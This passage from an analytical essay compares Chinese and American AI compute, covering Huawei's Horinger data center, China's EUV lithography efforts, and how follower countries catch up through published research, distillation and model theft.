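Epoch AI used satellite images to study Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. It estimated the buildings' power from the size and number of their cooling units, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. It concluded that the three working AI buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, together equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

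The Horinger data center in China has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Two other Chinese sites may match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a fourth building will raise the site's total to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December and a fifth to 141,000 in early 2028. The site has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far.

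At 40% of its peak speed, Horinger could still perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, somewhat more than xAI used for Grok 3.

Electricity and buildings explain little of the gap. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 GW of data center capacity in China and expect the United States to have 56 GW by the end of the year, a little over twice as much. These totals include ordinary data centers, and published estimates for China vary by a factor of 15.

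The difference in chips is about ten times larger. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, and Huawei's best chip does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will therefore produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect it to stay about four years behind until at least 2030.

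Chinese models trail by much less than Chinese chips do. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from China and are some months behind the American leaders. *Power Divide*, a newsletter post that cites Time magazine, puts the gap at roughly seven months since 2023. If training compute quadruples every year, it slightly more than doubles in seven months, while the largest sites differ by a factor of 14.

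Some of this contrast may be an illusion. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, including some they rent abroad, and American laboratories have stronger models they haven't released. Test scores can also overstate a model's ability, as Epoch AI found when it tried models on its own staff's work. But the contrast still suggests that methods spread between countries much more easily than chips do.

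### Are chips the clearer engineering target?

The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and export controls have kept all of them out of China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype in early 2025. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. People close to the project called it China's Manhattan Project.

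The chipmaking effort that Huawei coordinates resembles the Manhattan Project more closely than most projects that are compared to it. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes, and keeps teams isolated from one another. Former ASML engineers work at the laboratory under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble machine parts while cameras film each desk. The laboratory has also salvaged components from older ASML machines. The project has a definite goal of producing working chips by 2028, though people close to it think 2030 is more realistic.

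Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that success was technically feasible and only a matter of time because commercial machines already exist. Engineers can list what remains: a strong and reliable light source, very precise mirrors, and a machine that works day after day. Advanced chipmaking fits the definition of an engineering target much more clearly than AGI does.

The Five-Year Plan draws a similar distinction. It calls for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and several other technologies, but promises only to explore paths to AGI.

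A clear target can still take a long time to reach. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. A Chinese team that had a prototype in 2025 and took half as long from there would finish in 2034. Schaefer of Trivium China thinks a state can speed up chip development only so much.

The evidence from 2026 supports caution. In October a Chinese startup showed a 15-watt EUV light source with 90% domestic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's commercial machines use light sources of 250 watts or more. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor in Seoul, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results,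 so a prototype may attract money long before anyone can use it.

China has gone further with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that it started producing its own advanced version in 2026. But James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that China makes about five lithography machines a year, while ASML makes 130. The most important Chinese model also contains German lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times investigation described by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. As with the N1, knowing the physics does not give a country the skill to make the parts.

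Two other differences between chips and bombs make catching up harder. A few bombs are enough to deter an enemy, but a training cluster needs hundreds of thousands of chips, so a factory has to make them in large numbers with few defects. Chips also become outdated faster. The Soviet copy of a 1945 bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1949, but if China can make the chips of 2019 in 2030, Nvidia and TSMC will have had eleven years to improve on them. The Soviet bloc had this problem with computers. IBM announced its System/360 in 1964, and the bloc's copies appeared around 1972.

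China's government has one advantage that the sponsors of synthetic fuel lacked, because it can be the customer of last resort and pay almost any price. Domestic machines therefore do not have to beat ASML's on cost. A state that wants enough chips for one large cluster, and cares little what they cost, could get them well before its chip industry can compete abroad.

### What followers can copy

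China's record in AI models is weak evidence for state crash programs, because companies built the leading models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot AI, a startup, made Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, presents Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team". State computing centers and funding may well have helped such companies, but nobody has published figures showing how much.

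Followers under any government also benefit from published research. Chinese developers did not have to invent the transformer or repeat the experiments behind Chinchilla. They have gained from unpublished work too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, without explaining its training in detail. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and published its method. As with China's hydrogen bomb, much of the help seems to have come from knowing that the idea worked.

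Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains a weaker one to imitate them. It is cheap compared with pre-training. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the text used to train Chinchilla. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. A company can make distillation harder by blocking accounts and hiding its model's reasoning, but it cannot rule it out while it sells access to the model's answers.

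A spy could skip even that step by stealing the model itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that found companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing a model's parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on a single hard drive. Soviet engineers needed four years of mining and construction to turn Fuchs's description into a bomb, but a stolen model would work as soon as the thief had enough chips to run it.

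The number of chips would still matter. If Ord's estimate of the returns from extra agents holds, a country with 25 times the computing power could get roughly five to nine times as much work out of the same model and put part of that work into designing the next model. The country that stole the model would have to steal again or make its own discoveries, much as Soviet physicists had to move from the copied bomb of 1949 to their own design of 1951.

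These shortcuts weaken both parts of the inference about catching up. A country can get close to the frontier without a crash program, and without being the best at finding ideas, as long as it can learn from a leader. To overtake that leader, it needs more chips than it can yet make, or an idea the leader has missed.
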